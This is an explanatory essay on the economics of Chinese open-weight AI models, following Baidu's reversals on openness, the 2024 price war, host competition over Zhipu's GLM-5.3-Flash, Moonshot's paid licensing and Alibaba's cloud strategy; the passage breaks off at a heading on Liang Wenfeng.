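# Can Chinese AI labs make money while releasing their best models openly?

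## What open weights are, and how Baidu went from opposing them to releasing them

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the leading Chinese AI companies post the weights of strong models online for anyone to download. Training such a model costs at least millions of dollars, and the next one usually costs more. Can a company give away its best model and still pay to train the next one?

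Programmers usually mean more by "open source" than publishing weights. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025) defined open-source AI broadly, as publishing the software, tools, models and datasets so that others can use or redevelop them. Few companies go that far. A Chinese journal article on open and closed technology, *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨*, lists Meta's Llama 2 and 3 among the models whose training data stayed private. Participants in the Chinese debate nonetheless call any model with published weights "open source" (开源) and the rest "closed source" (闭源).

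Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it uses computing power every time, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. Most customers don't own the necessary chips, so they send their requests over an API, an interface to a model on someone else's servers, and pay by the token, a small piece of text. If the model is closed, the developer decides who may sell access to it. If the weights are open and the licence allows it, a third-party host can download them, rent chips and sell the same model to the same customers. The host has no training bill to recover, so it can charge just above the cost of inference. The developer has to match that price or offer something the host can't, such as a newer model or a better app.

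### Three tests

"Making money" can mean several things here, and a company can manage one of them while failing at another.

1. Does each sale cover the cost of serving it? If a million tokens sell for less than the chips and electricity behind them, more customers only mean bigger losses.
2. Does gross profit, the money left after those direct costs, cover research and the next training run?
3. Does the company earn more than it would with the same model closed?

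A company with 100 million yuan of revenue, 60 million of serving costs and 200 million of research costs would pass the first test, with a gross margin of 40%, but fail the second badly. Only the third test bears on openness, and it is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe the same company in the same year with its model closed. A loss-making open developer might have lost even more with a closed model that nobody had heard of. The best available evidence is indirect. It comes from companies that have changed policy or sold open and closed models side by side, and Baidu has done both.

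### Robin Li's case for staying closed

Baidu runs China's dominant search engine. It launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, ahead of its Chinese rivals, and kept the underlying ERNIE models closed. Through 2024 its founder and chief executive, Robin Li, was the best-known Chinese opponent of open models.

In an internal speech on 11 April 2024, Li argued that only closed models could earn enough to secure computing power and talent (Liu, 2024, *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says*). In TechNode's (2024) translation, he said, "Being closed source allows us to make money." By this reasoning, revenue buys the chips and researchers needed to build a better model, which brings in more revenue, but an open developer can never start this cycle. According to a Chinese news report of the same speech, relayed on a programmers' forum by tidb狂热爱好者 in *Robin Li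 does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*, Baidu had debated intensely whether to open ERNIE at its launch. It decided not to because others would surely publish models anyway, and one more from Baidu would make little difference.

If the loop works, open models should fall further behind, as Li predicted. Caixin's *In Depth* (2024) summarised his view that closed models would gain a growing edge as the technology advanced. Li repeated the general point in another internal speech, published on 11 September 2024 and available in English in Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). He told employees that developers who boasted of matching OpenAI's GPT-4o had often tuned their models to the tests, and that the real differences between models would grow.

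Zhou Hongyi, the head of the security company 360, had already called the claim that open models were inferior "nonsense" at the Harvard College China Forum in April 2024. Caixin noted that many took this as a reply to Li. Zhou had a commercial interest in open models. Interviewed by Ren and Yang (2024) in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, Zhou argued that China's best route was specialised models for particular business uses, which 360 wanted to sell. A firm that adapts models to narrow jobs benefits when someone else pays to train the general model.

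Li also claimed in April 2024 that the best foundation models in both China and the United States were closed. But a year earlier, Wang Xiaochuan, the chief executive of the startup Baichuan, thought that the United States had clearly embraced open models while China's direction was still uncertain, Li Jingya reported in *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model*. Wang had an interest on both sides, since Baichuan published open models and was also testing a large model for business customers.

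Li also objected to the comparison with Linux, the free operating system that thousands of programmers improve together. A programmer can read Linux's code, fix a fault and send the fix back, but nobody can do this with billions of weights, because no one can tell by looking why a given number has the value it has. Llama is open to contributions, Li said in the April speech, but Meta remains its main developer. Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the app company Cheetah Mobile, gave the most direct answer to this point, telling TMTPost in July 2024 that open models give researchers and small firms something to try, and that together these users form a huge feedback network, like "an army of ants".

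Both are partly right. Caixin described a team at a Shanghai university that used open models from Alibaba, Baichuan and others to build MindChat, a chatbot for psychological support. That work made the base models more useful without improving the models themselves or paying for their successors. Outside users can find faults and new applications for a developer, but they won't pay for training.

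Li's most careful argument was about cost. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) reports that Li told a Shanghai conference on 4 July 2024 that an open model needs more parameters (weights) to match a closed one, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. In the September speech, Li added that Baidu's many customers share the same chips and keep them more than 90% busy, while a company that installs an open model for itself may leave its chips idle. Li had also made the point about idle chips to developers in Shenzhen in April, according to *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S.* (Sun, 2024).

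The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose a server costs 90 yuan an hour and can produce 100 million tokens an hour at full load. At 90% use, a million tokens cost 1 yuan. At 9% use, they cost 10 yuan. But this is an argument against private installation rather than open weights, because a third-party host can pool thousands of customers just as Baidu does and keep its chips just as busy. Li's stronger point, in the same passage, was that users of a commercial model also share its research costs. A host's customers get the model more cheaply because the developer has borne those costs alone, which is good for the customers but bad on the second test.

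Some small users found open models cheaper even when they ran the models themselves instead of using a hosting company. Caixin reported that Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province, judged closed models too expensive and too risky, and in late 2023 chose Alibaba's open Qwen-72B. Liu ran it on Nvidia chips and found it as accurate as the closed alternatives.

In July 2024, Li called open models an "IQ tax" (智商税), Chinese slang for money people lose through their own gullibility, and the phrase stuck. TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* translates it as "intellectual tax". Li argued that closed models were both stronger and cheaper, so anyone who chose an open one for business had been fooled by the word "free". That same month, Fu Sheng used nearly the same insult for paid closed models. Fu told TMTPost that companies spend millions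 a year on them and end up with a showpiece that employees can't use. Fu conceded that closed models might be slightly better, but thought open ones were good enough for most jobs.

Fu was also describing a business plan. Cheetah Mobile was becoming a supplier of custom AI applications for companies. On its June 2024 earnings call, transcribed by MarketBeat (2024), Fu told investors that the company was fine-tuning (further training) nearly all the leading open models and recommended small models on customers' private clouds. The two sides' positions matched their commercial interests, since Li sold access to a model, while Zhou and Fu sold things that companies build on top of one. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but the endorsements of open weights came largely from firms that would not have to pay for training the best models.

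### The price war of May 2024

Li's loop depends on selling a closed model for well above its running cost. That became very hard in China in May 2024. DeepSeek, a research company funded by a hedge fund, released its open model V2 and charged 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens on its own API. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then priced its closed Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of a flagship Qwen model by 97% (Longport, *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren*, 2024). Within hours, Baidu made two of its smaller models, ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite, free.

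The number of companies using Alibaba's model platform rose from 90,000 to 230,000 in about two months, by Longport's account. But if all of them had been using the model with the 97% price cut, average use per company would have had to rise roughly 13-fold for revenue to recover. Alibaba could afford to wait for that, since it also rents out computing power. Some of the fall in prices reflected lower costs, and the rest came out of margins. In February 2025 Li said that model costs had dropped by more than 90% within a year, according to the World Governments Summit's *Baidu’s Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025).

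The episode damaged Li's position in two ways. V2's weights were public, so any host could offer it, and companies selling closed models of similar quality could not charge much more for long. Baidu was also now giving away access to closed models, which made it harder to argue that keeping models closed was what brought in revenue. Open weights were only part of the cause, since Doubao was closed and ByteDance could have undercut everyone without DeepSeek's help. Rich companies that want customers more than profit make it hard for anyone to make money selling tokens, whether their models are open or closed.

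It was especially hard on startups. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, had founded 01.AI, which Caixin counted among the supporters of open models in June 2024. Later that year Lee said training its model Yi-Lightning had cost about $3 million, a tiny sum next to American budgets. Yet in January 2025 Lee announced that 01.AI would stop training the largest models, which in Lee's view only big companies could afford, and part of its training team moved to Alibaba. The two statements are compatible because the cost of one successful run leaves out the failed experiments, the salaries and the larger run that has to follow, all of which count in the second test.

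### Baidu changes its mind, in part

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. It offered performance comparable to the world's best chatbots at a fraction of their development cost, as Fortune (2025) put it. Shanghai Jiao Tong University treated R1 and its predecessor V3 as the turning point in Chinese opinion, after which more and more of those involved came to doubt that AI advances only through companies competing in secret. For Li's argument the trouble was more specific. Here was a company with hardly any revenue from closed models that had nevertheless found the chips and the talent. (It had other money behind it, so R1 did not prove that open weights pay.)

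Baidu was already under pressure. Apple had reportedly struggled to get Baidu's model working on iPhones and was considering Alibaba instead (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). Baidu soon built DeepSeek's R1 into its own search engine. It made every tier of its chatbot free in March, weeks earlier than planned, Fortune reported.

Li explained the new policy to investors on the February 2025 earnings call, saying that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption" because people try an open model out of curiosity. *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5* (Li Dan, 2025) also reports that Baidu's advertising revenue fell 7% that quarter from a year earlier, while its AI cloud business grew 26%. It can make sense for a company in that position to give up some income from a model if the model brings in cloud customers. Li did not withdraw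 the earlier claims about running costs or about who improves a model. The argument for opening was that it would attract attention, and DeepSeek was getting a lot of attention in early 2025.

On 30 June 2025, Beijing time, Baidu published ERNIE 4.5 in ten variants. The Decoder called the release a major reversal and judged the benchmark results strong but not the best available. The models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying Baidu. Analysts quoted in SiliconANGLE's *China’s Baidu declares war on OpenAI and others by open-sourcing Ernie AI* (2025) expected the release to shift the industry's competition from performance to price. Price competition in China had already been under way for a year.

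Baidu's policy of opening its best model lasted one generation. The company unveiled ERNIE 5.0 at its annual conference on 13 November 2025 but did not release the weights, according to Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li* (2025). *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids* describes a much smaller open model that interprets images, which Baidu released at about the same time. In *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026), an interview held during the conference, Li said that opening a model gets it more attention, but "I don't think open source is the key for value creation". He said value depended on whether the applications built on a model earned more than the model cost. He also corrected the interviewer's wording, calling these models "open weight" because nobody could reproduce them without the training data.

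In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* found that Baidu was still keeping ERNIE 5.0 closed and older generations open. Baidu does not publish separate accounts for ERNIE, so the first two tests can't be applied to it, but its choices offer some evidence on the third. Having tried both policies, Baidu apparently concluded that it earns more by keeping its best model closed, and that older and smaller models are worth more to it as advertising. This is only one company's judgement, and ERNIE 4.5 was never the most sought-after model to host.

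### Did open models fall further behind?

Li's technical prediction can now be roughly checked using data from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is only weak evidence of how much capability a lab gains by keeping its models closed, because some Chinese models are closed and OpenAI has published an open one.

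The individual scores in the same data are more helpful:

| Released | Open weights | Closed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking: 145.3 | xAI's Grok 4: 147.4 | 2.1 |
| November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking: 145.1 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro: 154.0 | 8.9 |

The July difference is within the margin of error but the November one is larger, so the gap did widen over these four months, much as Li had said it would. Yet Alibaba's closed model from September 2025, Qwen3-Max, also scored 145.3, the same as its open model from July, so keeping a model closed did not by itself put Alibaba ahead. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen3-Max, since the version tested was not a reasoning model, and its margin of error is wide. The companies that pulled away in late 2025 were American companies with far more computing power, which may explain more of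 the gap than keeping their models closed does.

The gap narrowed again in July 2026, when the Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT, Fortune (2026) reported. It placed ahead of every closed model in one coding ranking run by the evaluation company Arena. One ranking doesn't show that the model matches its closed rivals overall, and Li's warning about models tuned to the tests still applies. On this evidence, the gap shrinks when a strong open model appears and grows when the American laboratories release their next generation. It has not widened steadily, as Li expected in 2024, or closed permanently.

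The commercial half of Li's prediction never depended on a large gap between open and closed models. According to Wallstreetcn, he claimed in the September 2024 speech that a company able to stay just six months ahead of its competitors might take 70% of the market. Even if open models always trail by less than a year, Li could still be right about which companies make money. That depends on how much customers will pay for the lead and whether the developers of open models can survive on the remaining revenue.

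## Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, which must earn their living from models

Unlike Baidu, which can pay for ERNIE out of search advertising, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot have no older business to draw on. They depend on revenue from their models and on investors' money. All three publish the weights of strong models, so they have to compete with hosting companies that sell access to those same models.

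### Twenty days of GLM-5.3-Flash

The clearest record of this competition comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose a model and have each request sent to one of the companies serving it. On 26 August 2026, Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, listed its cheap model GLM-5.3-Flash there and published the weights. The weights carry the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so hosts can sell access without paying Zhipu.

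张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* summarises Epoch AI's tracking of what happened next. The first outside hosts appeared within hours, and there were 12 after a day and 26 by 15 September. Eight of the 26 charged less than Zhipu. In 20 days Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model rose 17%, but Zhipu's daily volume fell 70%.

To see how this affects Zhipu's income, suppose customers initially spend $100 on the model and every host charges the same price. Suppose also that Zhipu keeps 24.6% of its sales as gross profit, which was its average API margin in the first half of 2026.

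| | At launch | 20 days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total customer spending | $100 | $117 |
| Other hosts' sales | $12 | $91.30 |
| Zhipu's sales | $88 | $25.70 |
| Zhipu's gross profit | $21.60 | $6.30 |

Zhipu ends up about $15.30 worse off. To get that back from the other hosts, it would have to charge them about 17% of their $91.30 in sales.

The real prices were not equal, though. Zhipu launched the model at half price, and OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* page shows that the discount ended on 9 September, so some customers may have left because the price had doubled. If Zhipu's margin on Flash is 24.6% at full price, it spends about 75 cents serving tokens with a list price of $1. At half price, it would have taken in 50 cents for those tokens and lost about 25 cents, so losing traffic in the first two weeks would have saved it money.

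The example also takes the initial $100 for granted. If Flash had been closed, Zhipu would have kept every sale but might have attracted fewer customers. Since Zhipu kept only 22% of the use, opening the model pays on this platform only if it raises total use to more than about four and a half times what a closed model would have had. The multiple would have to be higher if Zhipu could charge more for a closed model. Flash's early popularity is weak evidence that openness did not add that much. Zhipu first offered the model anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha, and it quickly became popular on OpenRouter before anyone outside the company could download it. The evidence is weak because anonymous trials like this are usually free.

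Outside hosts also handled about 75% of the requests for another Zhipu model, GLM-5, in the day before 16 September, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*. But OpenRouter's users are unusual because they can switch hosts without changing anything else, and they account for a small part of Zhipu's business. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that Flash handled 12.2 trillion tokens there in the week of 5 to 11 October. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) gives list prices of 15 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, a year of such weeks would be worth between $95 million and $320 million to Zhipu and all the other hosts combined. Zhipu's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied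 by twelve) was already about $1.6 billion in August, so most of its customers must be buying elsewhere, where switching to a cheaper host is harder.

### Zhipu's move from installation to API sales

Until recently, hosts hardly mattered to Zhipu. In 2025 it earned 73.7% of its revenue from on-premises deployment, which means installing and adapting models on a customer's own machines. The customers were government bodies, state-owned companies and banks. One project with a Hangzhou city investment group produced models for public transport, flood control and the upkeep of roads and bridges. Free downloads don't threaten this business much, because customers are largely paying for engineers' work. 张 puts the gross margin at about 48.8%.

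Yet Zhipu let this work shrink to 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026. According to its interim report, delivery and maintenance costs are fairly rigid, which limits economies of scale. Zhipu needs another team of engineers to serve a new bank, but mostly more chips to serve a new API customer.

The change lowered Zhipu's overall gross margin, which was about 41% in 2025 if API sales made up the rest of its revenue. The American research firm Rhodium Group estimated a margin of about 26% for the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The overall margin fell because API sales became a much larger share of revenue, even though the API margin rose from 18.9% to 24.6%.

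In exchange, Zhipu got growth, with annualized revenue in August more than 20 times the $74 million of January 2026. Zhipu has therefore achieved at least the revenue half of the cycle that Robin Li thought an open developer could never start.

Zhipu has not paid for its own research, though. It lost almost $500 million in 2025 on revenue of about $107 million, and investors have covered the difference. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) lists three rounds of fundraising in nine months:

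- about 4 billion yuan from its Hong Kong listing in January
- about 27 billion yuan from a sale of new shares in July
- $5 billion from shares and convertible bonds in September

Together these come to roughly $9.6 billion. At August's sales rate and a 26% margin, Zhipu would make about $420 million of gross profit a year, so it would take more than 20 years to earn as much as it raised. Another year of similar growth would greatly shorten that time, but Zhipu's training costs would probably rise too.

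### MiniMax's apps, platform and losses

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, grew through consumer apps such as Talkie, where people chat with invented characters, and Hailuo, which generates video. It kept its early language models closed and began publishing weights in January 2025 with MiniMax-01. According to its accounts for the first nine months of that year, the apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 1.77 million paid. The other 94% still cost money to serve, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%, compared with 69.4% for the platform that sells models to developers and companies.

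Open weights can't explain the 4.7%, because a host that downloads a MiniMax language model doesn't get Talkie's users. The platform's 69.4% is more encouraging for open developers, but part of the platform's income came from video and speech models that MiniMax keeps closed.

MiniMax's overall margin was 17.9% in the first half of 2026. That would mean the platform made up only about a fifth of revenue if the apps and the platform had each kept their 2025 margins. But customers used 20 times as many MiniMax tokens in July 2026 as in January, so the platform's share of revenue has probably grown and its margin has probably fallen.

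*Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* gives the company's loss as $512 million on sales of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, but part of that loss was not money spent. Before a startup lists, its investors usually hold preferred shares, which they can convert into ordinary shares or, in some circumstances, hand back for cash. Accountants can therefore treat these shares as a debt and revalue it regularly. When the startup's valuation rises, so does the debt, and the company reports a loss without having paid anyone. After the listing, the preferred shares become ordinary ones and these revaluation losses stop.

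In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million and gross profit of $20.8 million, and spent $296.9 million on research and development, 虎嗅网 reported. Research and development spending therefore exceeded gross profit by $276 million, before any marketing or office costs. That figure excludes share revaluations, as does the company's own adjusted loss of $293 million. MiniMax attributed much of the growth in research spending to cloud fees for training models more often.

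To pass the second test at a 17.9% margin, MiniMax would need about 14 times as much revenue to cover that research bill. At 65%, Rhodium's estimate for Anthropic, it would need about four times as much. MiniMax was approaching the lower figure by late summer, with annualized revenue of about $800 million, or $400 million per half-year. So its low margin is now a bigger problem than a shortage of customers, and competition from hosts makes the margin harder to raise.

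### A tenth of the American revenue

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, put the combined annualized revenue of seven Chinese developers at about $10.7 billion, compared with about $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together.

| Company | Annualized revenue | Valuation as a multiple of that revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 |
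| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 |
| Zhipu | $1.6–1.8 billion | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | not given |

Of the others, ByteDance had about $4 billion and Alibaba $2.4 billion, China Money Network reported. It put DeepSeek at $0.5 billion, though Epoch AI estimated about twice that. The American total is also slightly inexact because, when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, according to Epoch. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a tenfold gap.

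Open weights don't explain the whole gap. ByteDance keeps its main models closed and still earns about a sixteenth of what Anthropic does. Chinese developers also charge far less. Rhodium found that a standard task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most leading Chinese models, against $2 to $4 on the most expensive Claude. Customers in China pay little for text models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the country's main AI conference, so the labs now depend on foreign demand for growth. MiniMax already earns 73% of its revenue abroad.

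Hosts also take most of the money from foreign demand. On Vercel, an American platform for app developers, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June 2026 but received less than 4% of spending, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026). The average token from a closed model therefore cost about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. Some of the spending on open-weight models goes to hosts rather than developers, and Rhodium noted that cloud platforms usually pay the original developer no licence fee.

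The pessimistic reading is that releasing models openly has brought the labs enormous use but no reliable way to charge for it. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models handled more than half of all OpenRouter tokens in the week to 22 November, yet the labs that trained them still depend on investors' money. If they have to sell more shares to fund each new model, they can stay in business only while stock market investors are willing to buy. Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek together raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion in the whole of 2025.

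Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that Moonshot can still sell API access and subscriptions after others start hosting its model, and that wide adoption increases its influence even when it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone. On this view, many of the hosts' customers would never have been Moonshot's, so it loses nothing when they pay someone else. The chip shortage is real, and Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

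Openness has helped these models reach American companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding startup Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending partly by moving employees to Kimi and GLM. Some companies like these would probably not send their data to a server in Beijing, however low the price.

The GLM-5.3-Flash figures allow a rough check of Chan's argument that other hosts reach customers the lab couldn't. In the worked example, those hosts' sales grew by about $79, but only $17 of that was new spending. The other $62 was business that Zhipu had been serving itself a few weeks earlier. So for Flash on OpenRouter, about a fifth of the hosts' gain fits the argument. The share may be much higher for a large model that needs more chips, or among big companies that buy through Amazon or Microsoft. But the lab earns nothing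 from those customers either unless it can charge the host.

### Moonshot tries to charge the hosts

Moonshot made its name with Kimi, a closed chatbot. In July 2025, half a year after DeepSeek's R1 had drawn attention away from it, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2. Chan's argument is one plausible reason, since a startup that can't match its rivals' chips or advertising can still get developers to try a good free model. K2's licence imposed few conditions, though very large commercial users had to display the model's name in their products.

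Kimi K3's licence, released on 27 July 2026, lets most people download, change and run the model freely. But a company that sells access to models must sign a separate paid commercial agreement with Moonshot if it and its related companies have annualized revenue above $20 million. Because the threshold covers the whole group, a company like Amazon can't avoid the rule by hosting K3 through a small subsidiary. Small hosts need no agreement, and nor do companies of any size that run K3 only for internal use. Small hosts can therefore keep undercutting Moonshot until they pass the threshold.

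Goldman Sachs expected others to follow, predicting that Chinese developers could start charging cloud platforms to host their models, an idea it called "paid weights". Dina (2026) reported this the day after K3's release in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, naming Moonshot and Zhipu as candidates.

Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from selling K3, according to a Reuters report in August. The talks were then at an early stage, and the two sides still had to agree on how to audit token use and who could see the data. At 30%, the deal would suit a lab short of chips, because Moonshot would get 30 cents of each dollar of K3 sales without having to serve the model itself. Zhipu keeps less than 25 cents of each dollar it sells through its own API, after paying for the chips. But to make a profit, the cloud company would have to serve K3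 for less than 70 cents per dollar of sales, which is below Zhipu's cost of about 75 cents.

Zhipu has a similar arrangement with Amazon, which added GLM-5.3, the larger sibling of Flash, to its Bedrock service in October 2026 and agreed to share the revenue. Zhipu has signed such agreements with several other cloud companies, 张 reported, but has not disclosed the percentages. The Amazon deal is only limited evidence that companies will pay for open weights, because Zhipu had delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights over security concerns and Amazon may have been paying for a model it couldn't download.

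Collecting from a host that doesn't want to pay would be harder. American copyright law generally protects only what humans create, and a model's weights are produced by an automated training process, so a court might decide that nobody owns them. Moonshot could still rely on the licence as a contract, but a host that got the file from someone else might argue that it never agreed to it. Moonshot would also have to find out which model a host was really running and how much the host earned from it. A large cloud company has reasons to sign anyway, such as avoiding a lawsuit and getting early access to the next model. Smaller hosts, which made up most of the competition for GLM-5.3-Flash, have less to lose.

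There is little evidence of actual payment. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* found that licensing was not a mainstream source of income for Chinese open models, and there is very little public data on fees. Neither Moonshot nor Zhipu has disclosed how much hosts have paid it.

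## Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies with income or backing beyond model sales

Moonshot has to persuade cloud companies to pay for the right to sell Kimi K3. Alibaba is one of the companies selling it, and also trains the Qwen models and publishes many of them. When a customer rents Alibaba's chips to run an open model, Alibaba gets paid no matter who trained the model.

### How a free model could sell computing power

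Alibaba reasons that developers will try Qwen because it is free to download, and that some will build products on it. As those products gain users, they will need more computing power, and most developers don't own enough chips. Some will rent from Alibaba, which can also sell them storage, databases and networking.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in August 2026 that "a thriving open-source model ecosystem drives greater demand for our cloud computing services", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Joe Tsai, the chairman, has publicly made much the same argument, saying that Alibaba can give the model away because it charges for the computing that users need.

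The early steps clearly work. Wu said that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times and built more than 300,000 other models from them. The last step, turning these users into cloud customers, is doubtful because a developer in Texas can run Qwen on Amazon's servers without paying Alibaba. Download counts don't show how many people became cloud customers.

Alibaba also free-rides on other companies' models. On the same call, its managers said that Qwen brings in most of the revenue on their model platform, but that revenue from other companies' models is "not small" and earns a very similar gross margin. So Alibaba can make about as much gross profit on each yuan of K3 sales as on each yuan of Qwen sales, although Moonshot paid to train K3.

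The managers said they keep training Qwen because they want to build much more capable AI, and because strong models of their own help them charge more for computing power. Qwen also protects the company in case other developers stop publishing their weights, though the managers did not mention this.

### Three measures of Alibaba's AI business

Reported figures for Alibaba's AI sales often differ by a factor of 15, depending on what they include. The first two amounts below come from 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026), and the last comes from the August call.

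| Measure | Amount per quarter | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cloud revenue | 61.0 billion yuan (July–September 2026) | All cloud services, including those that Alibaba's other businesses use |
| AI-related products | 17.9 billion yuan (July–September 2026) | Rented AI computing power, model access and AI applications |
| Model and application services | About 4 billion yuan (August 2026 rate) | Access to Qwen and other companies' models, and probably some applications |

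Wu gave the last figure as an annualized 16 billion yuan for "model and application services", but in a later answer on the same call, the figure referred to model access alone. Either way, model access makes up at most about 7% of Alibaba's cloud revenue.

Alibaba's total cloud revenue rose 53% from a year earlier and its cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64%, which the company attributed largely to adoption of AI-related products, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. But these figures don't show that open weights caused the growth, because AI-related revenue also includes sales to customers such as a carmaker that rents chips to train a self-driving system or a bank that uses a closed Qwen model.

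ByteDance is a useful comparison because it keeps its main models closed. Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, handled 49.5% of the tokens that large models processed on China's public clouds in 2025, 张 reported, citing the research firm IDC. Its revenue from model access was about $221 million that year, and by September 2026 its annualized revenue was about $4 billion. Demand for AI in China was evidently strong enough for a closed seller to grow at least as quickly as Alibaba.

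Alibaba's cloud business made an operating profit of about 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, a margin of 14.5%, by the company's adjusted measure. The division that trains Qwen and runs the Qwen app lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026). Together they lost about 1.7 billion yuan, which Alibaba's online shopping business could easily cover. Alibaba would have most of that loss even if it published nothing, since it would still have to train Qwen and run a free app.

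Suppose that closing every Qwen model would double Alibaba's sales of model access, adding about 4 billion yuan a quarter. To make up for those lost sales, open weights would have to bring in roughly 4 billion yuan of other cloud business, or about 7% of what those other services already earn. In practice they would need to bring in a bit more, because AI products have higher margins than the rest of the cloud. The strategy could therefore pay off even if only a small part of the cloud's growth came from people who started with a free model.

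A shortage of chips, though, makes it harder for Alibaba to make money from free models through its cloud business. In August, Alibaba's managers expected AI computing power to stay scarce until at least 2030. In November, Wu cut the cloud business's growth forecast for the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%, 王 reported. If Alibaba can already rent out nearly every chip it has, attracting more developers mainly lets it raise prices, so free models are worth more to a cloud company with spare capacity.

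### Alibaba's changes of course in 2026

In spring 2026 Alibaba seemed to be giving up on releasing its best models openly. It launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud, ChinaTalk reported. This fitted its plans at the time, since its managers said in March that they expected model access to become the cloud unit's largest product by revenue, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*.

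Lin Junyang, who had led the Qwen team, had also left by then. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* attributes his departure to a clash with Wu, who wanted to make more money from AI, while Lin was said to believe firmly in open models. The newsletter treats the clash as confirmed but names no source, and the part about open models is hearsay. The two may well have disagreed about commercial pressure, but a simple split, with Lin for open models and Wu for closed ones, fits badly with what Wu did next.

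On 3 August Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model at the time, and promised to publish the weights the following week. It charged Chinese customers 12 yuan per million input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). On 20 August Wu confirmed that the weights had come out the week before, so only Alibaba could offer the model for about a week after launch.

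Opening Qwen3.8-Max suited Alibaba's cloud strategy. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary company's machines, so nearly everyone who wants to use it has to rent computing power. Alibaba was already serving it on large clusters of its own Zhenwu chips. One of the managers also told investors that selling access through an API was only a "short-term transitional approach", and that AI companies would eventually charge for finished products and results. The manager called this a personal view and said colleagues disagreed.

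Then in November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba claimed that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, customers might pay considerably more for it than for Qwen3.8-Max, and Alibaba would lose more revenue by letting other companies host it. The chip shortage is another possible reason to withhold the weights, since a company that can't serve everyone would rather serve the customers who pay most. These are guesses at Alibaba's motives, and it could still publish the weights later.

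### Liang Wenfeng's reasons for openness

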